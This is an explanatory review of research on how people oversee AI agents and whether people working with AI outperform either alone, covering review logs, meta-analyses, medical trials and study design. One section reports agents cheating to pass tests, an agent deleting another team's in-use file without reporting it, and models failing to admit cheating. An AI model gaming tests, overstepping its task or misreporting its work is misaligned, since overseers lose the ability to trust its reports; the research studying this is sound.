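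Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, because better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they can't tell habit from justified trust.

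### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Many experienced users stop approving each step and instead interrupt when they see a problem. Anthropic analysed how people used Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026, when manual approval was still the default. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

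Anthropic plausibly sees the interruptions as a sign of active supervision, but people who don't approve actions beforehand have no other way to stop the agent partway. The figures also don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These shares are approximate because Claude classified the reasons.

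The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In the clinic example, asking whether a patient with two appointments should get two reminders would have prevented the first mistake. Such questions may have a downside, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues accepted more faulty answers after a chatbot asked about their preferences.

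The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. With the automated check, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Users therefore depend more on what they can find out afterwards.

### Can people find the mistake in a long log?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used the agent for tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the price of a child's ticket because it couldn't find the real one.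 Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. On another task, the log listed three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the log.

In the second study, people judged finished tasks using one of three summaries. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary covered different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and an agent can make mistakes while carrying out a sensible plan.

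The third study compared the ordinary log with a new display that linked a checklist to the relevant parts of the log. People judged answers that Magentic-UI had produced with GPT-5 (2025), and half of those answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

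Judging from the published averages, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display saved time but didn't help them catch more errors, and accuracy rose slightly because they rejected fewer right answers. It also seems to have made people more confident in their mistakes, although the study is too small to estimate this effect precisely.

The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. They were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly logged it as complete. The researchers also wrote the checklists by hand, and a program might write worse ones.

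Participants found the list of assumptions useful because it showed choices the agent had made without asking. A line such as "Assumed that one reminder a day is enough" would let the clinic manager spot the faulty rule without reading the log. But the list helps only if it includes the relevant assumption.

### Passed tests and the agent's own report

Developers sometimes treat passing tests as evidence that an agent's code is correct, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Tests are useful, but they cover only what someone thought to test, and an agent may pass them without doing the job. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments on six leading models, telling agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated.

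How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. It measures cheating as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rate among 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs.

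The same "all tests passed" message can therefore mean very different things. Suppose these rates applied to a coding task where honest work passes the tests 80% of the time and cheating always does. About 1% of the passes would come from cheating at the lowest rate, and about 68% at the highest. The share on a real project could be quite different, because it depends on the task and the tests. The rates are also uncertain, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

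An agent may not report the harm it caused. Faisal describes an example from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the task had succeeded.

People cannot rely on an agent to tell them whether it broke any rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of recent models and found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the models did not consistently admit this when asked, and sometimes described what they had done as allowed.

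Users get stronger evidence from sources the agent didn't write. The clinic manager could compare the patient records with a backup from before the task and check a list of changed files generated from the files themselves. The manager could also book two appointments on the same day for an invented patient and see which reminders arrive. That would take a few minutes and expose the faulty rule, even though every remaining test had passed.

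## Do people with AI do better than either would alone?

A doctor who uses a chatbot may make fewer mistakes than before but still more than the chatbot would make alone. Researchers therefore distinguish augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either would alone. Jain and colleagues achieved synergy in fact-checking by sending people only the sentences for which the AI checker's confidence was low.

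Augmentation is much easier to achieve than synergy. Suppose a person gets 60% of questions right and an AI gets 80%. If the person copies the AI on a random half of the questions, they score about 70% without judging any of the answers. For synergy, they would have to score more than 80%. But augmentation can still be the right goal when a person has to make the decision for legal, ethical or safety reasons.

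### The average result across 420 papers

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes one that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. It covers experiments on people working with generative AI, including LLMs and image generators. The run of 26 October 2026 used 1,955 effects from 420 papers. An effect is one comparison on one measure, so a single experiment can supply several.

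Some experiments measure accuracy and others measure speed or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, the researchers use Hedges' g:

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of people with AI, M₂ is the average score they are compared with, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The correction c is slightly below 1 and matters only in small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means people with AI scored about five points higher on average.

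The table compares these results with *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis that the same researchers did by hand. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
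| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects behind these figures | 370 | 1,955 for the comparison with people alone, 171 for the other |

Both analyses found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation) but did not outperform the better of the two alone (synergy). The analyses share almost no studies, which makes the pattern more convincing. The larger loss in 2026 could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that synergy has become rarer.

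The evidence on synergy is much thinner than one would expect from the total of 1,955. Most experimenters did not measure the AI alone, so the 171 effects come from only 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest. The method may also exaggerate the loss. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one of them ahead in any experiment, and the combination is then compared with a score that luck has raised.

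Results also varied widely between experiments. An estimated 93% or so of this variation for augmentation, and about 94% for synergy, reflected real differences rather than chance (a measure called I²). The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard method for estimating missing studies found none, but the true gain may still be below 0.53.

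### When the combination wins

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. When classifying bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

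AutoAnalysis found that working with AI improved people's results more when the AI alone did better than the people alone. We would expect this if people mostly copy the AI, because a stronger AI gives them more right answers to copy. AI may therefore help people most on tasks where human input improves the AI's results least.

Dividing the work may be more promising. In the 2026 results, augmentation and synergy were greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had decided in advance which parts each would do, and their average effect was positive but could have been due to chance.

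The type of task may matter too. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when it was to create something, such as a text or image (g = 0.19, which could be due to chance). In the 2026 analysis, AI outperformed people mainly in decisions, and the two performed more alike in creative work.

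Explanations of the AI's answers made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. That improvement may have come only from people following the AI more often, not from judging its answers better.

All these patterns are correlations. Experiments that divide the work may also use better software or more skilled people, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of patterns they tested.

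### How far to trust an automated review

In AutoAnalysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then read the papers it could find, accepted 420 and extracted their results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

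The researchers checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they describe as a "sanity check". Finding no mistakes in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain one. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. Some mistakes would matter more than others. For example, lower is better for completion time, so the program has to reverse the sign of the result, and a gain would be recorded as a loss if it didn't.

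The rules for choosing papers also affect the results. AutoAnalysis includes only peer-reviewed papers in English. Peer review takes months, so its averages won't reflect the newest models.

### A separate ability to work with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They reanalysed the *ChatBench* dataset (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which American online workers answered multiple-choice exam questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered three questions alone, then nine more while chatting with one of two models from 2024, GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Some had to answer each of the nine questions alone before they could chat. Everyone earned 10 cents for each right answer.

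Riedl and Weidmann used data from 667 people and 396 questions. Their statistical model comes from exam scoring, where a person's chance of success depends on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. They gave each person two abilities:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − β

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability alone and κ is their ability with AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is the change in that difficulty when they have AI. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a right answer, 1 means about 73%, and 2 means about 88%. Because each question has its own difficulty, getting easy questions doesn't make a person look more able than they are.

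Two abilities per person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted the answers clearly better than a single ability did, which suggests that working with AI takes more than the skills people use alone. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 overall and 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. Six questions measure ability more precisely than three, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.34. Even using the 0.64 figure, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that at least 38% of the variation in people's ability with AI is unrelated to their ability when working alone.

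On average, people did 24 percentage points better with GPT-4o than alone, and 16 points better with Llama. Riedl and Weidmann call this synergy, which they define as a gain from the joint process that neither the person's nor the AI's contribution explains. But a gain over people working alone is usually called augmentation.

People with low ability gained most. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI narrowed the skill gap by 59%, but they measure the gap by variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation fell by about 35%. Part of the narrowing occurred because the most able people had little room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

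Riedl and Weidmann think that people who work well with AI are better at inferring what it knows and needs to be told. An LLM rated users' messages for signs of this, such as giving background or checking whether the AI had understood. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well people did on their own. The difference between these two links was only just statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that a clear message could earn both a high rating and a good reply even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew.

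### Questions the AI "could not solve"

Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved with the AI even on questions it could not solve alone, so they can't just have been copying its answers. They estimate that someone with a 50% chance of answering such a question alone would have about a 69% chance with the AI. On questions the AI could solve, the figure would be 80%.

But this argument depends on how researchers test the AI. Riedl and Weidmann counted a question as solvable if the model got it right more than half the time when it had to reply with a single letter. In the conversations, the same model could write out its working, which helps a great deal in mathematics. Chang and colleagues ran both kinds of test. The table averages their results across subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each.

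| Who answered | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, replying with one letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free to write | 87% | 64% |
| People with the AI, without answering first | 78% | 69% |

By the one-letter test, people with either model did better than both people alone and the model alone. But when GPT-4o could write freely, it scored nine points higher alone than people did with it. As in the two meta-analyses, this is augmentation without synergy: people did better with the model than without it, but not better than the model alone.

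People using Llama still scored about five points higher than Llama alone. But people alone were much better than Llama at the moral questions and worse at everything else. Leaving the moral questions to people and the rest to Llama would have scored about 70% without any conversation between them. People who had to answer alone before using Llama scored slightly higher, at 73%.

The model must therefore have been able to answer many of the "unsolvable" questions in a conversation, so people may have copied right answers after all. Riedl and Weidmann avoid this problem in a further analysis, which uses the free-writing test and covers cases where the person and the AI would each probably have been wrong alone. In those cases, people with AI did 4.6 percentage points better (plausible range 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by following whichever of the two was more accurate. Conversation therefore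 seems to add something, but the gain may be small.

The conversations show how such gains could arise. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost never got right alone but a person answered correctly after chatting with it. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the chat, perhaps because of how the person asked. Some of the other right answers may have been lucky guesses, since a random guess among four options has a one in four chance of being right.

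People working with an AI can also get a question wrong that the AI answers correctly alone. GPT-4o alone answered some questions correctly in all 50 attempts, yet more than 300 conversations about those questions ended with the person giving a wrong answer. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. People had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem needed. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so such mistakes may be rarer when people can paste in a written question. But people asking about a symptom such as chest pain usually have to describe it in their own words.

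### Is a conversation better than advice?

To test whether conversation makes the difference, Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar model to Bansal and colleagues' experiments with reviews and law school questions. In those experiments, the AI showed a fixed answer, usually with an explanation, and people couldn't reply. People with AI did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, and their gains came from questions that it got right. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that people mostly defer to the AI when its advice is one-way, but that in conversation they can work out answers that the AI alone would miss.

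The comparison is not entirely fair, because everyone in Bansal and colleagues' experiments saw wrong advice on those 23 questions, whereas people in ChatBench may have seen correct advice on a question that the AI had failed in the one-letter test.

It was also the one-way advice that produced synergy, usually defined as people with AI doing better than both people alone and the AI alone. This happened on the beer reviews, the book reviews and the law questions, although the lead on the 20 law questions might not hold for a different set. People and the AI were about equally good at these tasks, which leaves more room for synergy than pairing people with GPT-4o on mathematics.

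A more direct test found no benefit from conversation. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), 42 people adjusted the numerical predictions of a deliberately weakened model. Some could ask an LLM for help understanding the model, while others had a fixed list of questions and answers. People's average error was 99, compared with 121 for the model alone, so they corrected some of its mistakes. But those with the LLM did no better than those with the list (101 compared with 98). The experiment was small and concerned explanations of a prediction model, so conversation could still help with other tasks.

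Riedl and Weidmann therefore disagree with AutoAnalysis less than the two conclusions suggest. Both find that people do better with AI than without it. They differ on whether people with AI do better than AI alone, and much of that difference comes from the one-letter test. The strength of the AI matters too, because people can't improve on an AI that gets every question right. ChatBench also covers only exam questions, while AutoAnalysis averages over many kinds of work. The two methods also measure different things, since people can differ in how well they work with AI even if most of them would score higher by copying it.

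### When strong models don't help patients

Medical advice is a hard test of conversation with an AI, because patients often don't know which details matter. In a 2025 trial from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of invented medical cases. Some used an LLM to work out what was wrong and where to seek care, and others used any source they liked. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full descriptions, but people using the same models did so only about 35% of the time. These people did no better than those without an assigned LLM at naming a condition or deciding where to seek care, so the trial found neither augmentation nor synergy.

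Breda, Yousif and colleagues (*SymptomAI*, 2026) attribute most of this drop to people giving the model incomplete or misleading information. They tested whether an AI can get the missing details by interviewing the patient. In the study, 13,917 people with real symptoms used the Fitbit app to talk to one of five versions of an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked follow-up questions.

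The researchers compared the AI's five suggested diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said a clinician had given them. The versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. Their lists included the clinician's diagnosis in roughly three-quarters of cases. It made little difference whether the AI followed a standard list of medical questions or chose its own.

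This suggests that a chatbot can get better information by asking for it. But Breda and colleagues measured the AI's diagnoses, not what people believed or did afterwards. A patient who sees five possible conditions still has to decide which to take seriously and whether to see a doctor.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI interviewer with urgent care patients at an American hospital. The final diagnosis was on the AI's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%. Patients could discuss the list with their doctor, so they didn't have to judge it alone. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI improved care.

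*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that did measure what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without an LLM. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the LLM and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that even with 9,691 patients, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers did not test the LLM alone, so the trial can't show whether the clinicians improved on its advice.

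## What do these studies leave unmeasured?

The Kenyan trial was unusual because its clinicians were treating real patients. Most experiments on reliance recruit people online, assign them questions and end after one session. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI. These designs let researchers grade every answer and compare groups fairly, but the results may not apply to a pharmacist with a patient waiting.

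### Novices with nothing at stake

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, told people solving fraction problems that wrong answers carried no penalty and right ones didn't affect their pay. Under those rules, copying an AI's answer is a sensible way to finish early, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would do with their own tax returns. Bonuses for correct answers only partly solve this problem, because they don't always reduce over-reliance and losing a small bonus is far less serious than harming a patient.

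A remedy that works on an artificial task may also fail on a realistic one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that signing a pledge helped people find rare targets among meaningless letters, but not cancers in mammograms.

Professionals can make some of the same mistakes as novices, despite knowing more. *The message matters*, a paper on computer-aided mammogram reading, cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers. It also cites research that lists cancer's rarity as one reason expert readers miss it.

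### Simulated advice

With a simulated AI, researchers can decide which answers are wrong and show everyone the same mistakes, but those mistakes may be unrealistic. If a program picks questions at random to answer wrongly, some of them will be easy for people, so the errors will be obvious. A real model is more likely to fail on hard questions, where people are also unsure. So experiments with random errors may make people look better at catching mistakes than they are.

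Some experiments have the opposite problem, because their AI is never wrong. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 (2025) the solution to each fraction problem in advance. This suited their study of what happens when people lose access to good help, but it can't show whether people would notice bad help. Using a model's real answers avoids both problems, although the model may be outdated by the time the study is published.

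### Why rare errors are hard to study

In most experiments, the AI is wrong far more often than a good model would be in everyday use. The simulated AI in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments was wrong 29% or 36% of the time, and in several other studies, half the answers were wrong by design. By comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 got about 13% of its answers wrong on a test of deliberately hard factual questions.

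An AI's error rate can change whether accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones matters more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the advice was wrong in 25% of cases. People rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they rejected about two right answers for every wrong one. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 2% of the time, they would reject about 35 right answers for every wrong one. They would probably learn to reject fewer answers, but the experiment can't show how many fewer.

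If researchers used a more accurate AI, they would see too few errors. At a 2% error rate, 50 answers contain one error on average, and 36% of people who read 50 answers would see none (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new interface cuts over-reliance from 50% to 40%, researchers need people's decisions on about 385 wrong answers in each group. The table shows what that would take if each person judged 20 answers.

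| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors each person sees | Answers needed per group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 770 | 39 |
| 25% | 5 | 1,540 | 77 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 19,250 | 963 |

The real numbers would be higher, because the calculation treats one person's decisions as unrelated to each other.

Raising the error rate makes an experiment affordable, but it may also make people more alert. Psychologists have found a "low-prevalence effect", in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect is hard to remove. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that making people wait before they respond does not eliminate it, and that studies disagree about whether having two people search helps. This research concerns searching images, not reading text. But if the effect also applies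 to AI answers, people who catch half the errors when half the answers are wrong would catch a smaller share in daily life, where errors are rarer.

### Forced first answers

The first answer in a two-step task can change how people use the AI. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this with 130 people and two well-known puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first guess. One group had no help, another could click on prepared questions to get ChatGPT's answers, and a third could try each puzzle alone, then saw it again with the same questions available.

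| Group | Puzzles solved | ChatGPT questions used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 33% | – |
| AI available at once | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then AI | 67% (38% before the AI) | 1.33 |

People who could answer before seeing the AI's response used the AI about twice as much as those who couldn't. The first attempt may have shown them that they needed help, rather than making them cling to their own answers. They also had a second try at each puzzle, which could explain some of their improvement. ChatGPT's answers were always right, so using it more could only help. With an unreliable AI, the same step might have increased over-reliance. A two-step experiment can therefore make people look either more or less dependent on AI than they normally are, so researchers can't correct for the bias by assuming it always runs in one direction.

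### Developers who felt faster

Researchers often ask people whether an AI or an interface helped them, but the answers can be badly wrong. The best-known example is a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they regularly worked on. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

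The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, according to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, notes that the same results can also be reported as a 24% increase in developers' total hours with AI, because long tasks count for more in a total than in an average of ratios. With a method suited to small samples, the plausible range ran from 0.2% faster to about 42% slower, which just includes no difference. But even that range is far from the 20% saving developers believed they had made, so the evidence that they misjudged the AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

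METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both plausible ranges included no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. Pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, so the 2025 slowdown should not be read as a finding about current tools.

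Meanwhile, people have begun to report larger benefits from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates for the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

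People also misjudge AI on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people on simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56. People expected a chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. They estimated the time without help about right, but expected tasks to take 43 seconds with the chatbot when they took 86, more than half of it spent writing the request. Experience within one session did not correct the mistake. People who had just used AI were more likely to choose it again (44.5% of tasks, compared with 27.7%) and more inclined to think it saved time.

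### Do people know how well they did?

People who use AI also tend to overestimate how many answers they got right. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; journal version late 2025), 246 people solved 20 law school admission problems with AI. They scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. A second study with 452 people gave similar results.

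According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessment, which gave them a reason to be honest. Most participants rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. Without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning–Kruger effect. This pattern disappeared when people used AI, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately.

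People often overrate themselves without AI too, so a four-point overestimate doesn't show how much the AI added. The film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues are better evidence that AI can inflate confidence, because the researchers randomly assigned access to it. However, their AI was almost always wrong.

Questionnaires about AI skills have the same weakness as other self-reports. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own skills with generative AI did not predict how they managed their use of an LLM or how well they did on a science task.

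### Can simulated users replace people?

If an LLM could simulate a user, researchers could run thousands of trials cheaply, even when the AI's errors are rare. Some evidence supports this idea. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a 2024 project in which LLMs reproduced about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments. But the models' training data may have included published experiments, which would make those results easier to reproduce than people's responses to a new interface.

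Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested simulated users on the quiz game from *REL-A.I.*, which showed players only the start of an AI's reply. For college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90% of the time after confident phrases and 15% after doubtful ones. One small model relied on it 95% and 83% of the time, respectively, and another never did. The best simulated user, based on Mistral Small (2024), missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between quiz subjects were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no differences would have been off by 4.6. Wang and Hu used open-weight models that are now old, so stronger ones may do better.

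Simulated users can also give a false picture of how well an AI serves different people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shop customers with real ones in four countries, all dealing with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded with 31% of real Americans on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated customers, and with 39% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Part of these gaps may be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each. But this sorting can't explain why the simulation was less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average gap of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), since both groups were compared with the same simulated results.

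*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) used ratings of news headlines and found that LLMs could show whether an effect existed and in which direction, but not reliably how large it was. Judging a warning requires knowing the size of its effects, because it can put people off right answers as well as wrong ones.

Simulated users may be more useful for preparing a study than for replacing its participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to find questions that groups of people might interpret differently, so researchers can fix the wording before real people answer.

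### Skills and habits over months

People's behaviour can change even within an hour. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. Right after a visible failure, they resolved 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they resolved only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an experiment could overestimate people's caution if it tests them soon after an obvious mistake.

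Trust can rise or fall over longer periods. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that trust fell for 17% of students after their first use of an assistant and for 37% after extended use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and found that they came to see AI as more reliable. Neither result shows whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

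Few studies measure whether people keep the skills they need to check an AI. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that even the long-term research mostly measures whether people rely on AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. Someone who correctly accepts every answer from an excellent AI can get a perfect reliance score while possibly losing the ability to notice its mistakes.

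Short experiments show that using AI can leave people less practiced at solving problems themselves. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had used GPT-5 for about ten minutes to solve fraction problems then solved 57% of problems without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. Part of this gap came from how the researchers excluded weak participants. A second experiment corrected that and found a smaller difference, 71% compared with 77%. People who said they had asked mainly for answers scored 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints scored 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between these groups may explain the gap.

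*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found something similar with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overestimated how well they would later do alone. Neither study followed people long enough to show a lasting loss of skill.

The most discussed long-term evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. But the study compared only three months before with three months after and had no control group. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections,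 including that the two groups of patients differed and that other measures of detection did not clearly fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

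| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved with AI, but neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For experienced doctors, the plausible range includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested how well doctors spot growths on video, so neither measured how well people judge written answers.

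### Better studies and their limits

Field experiments study people doing their own work, where mistakes matter to them, but METR found that people may refuse to take part if they have to give up AI. METR is considering higher pay, shorter experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option stops people from holding back particular tasks, but it may drive away even more of the developers who value AI most. Researchers who study interfaces can avoid much of this problem by letting everyone use the AI and varying only the warnings or sources. They still have to find out later which answers were right. It is also hard to justify withholding a warning from some patients' doctors when there is good reason to think it prevents harm.

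Researchers can solve the problem of grading by planting errors on purpose. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners when they have spotted one. In a laboratory test by Becker and colleagues, adding 50 such "probes" to 250 ordinary images helped students find rare targets. The probes raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%, and the improvement seems to have come from making targets appear more common. Planted errors can therefore make people more careful than usual, which is good for safety but distorts a measurement of their normal behaviour. The probes also helped mainly with targets that resembled them, so planting wrong doses might not help a doctor notice a missing treatment.

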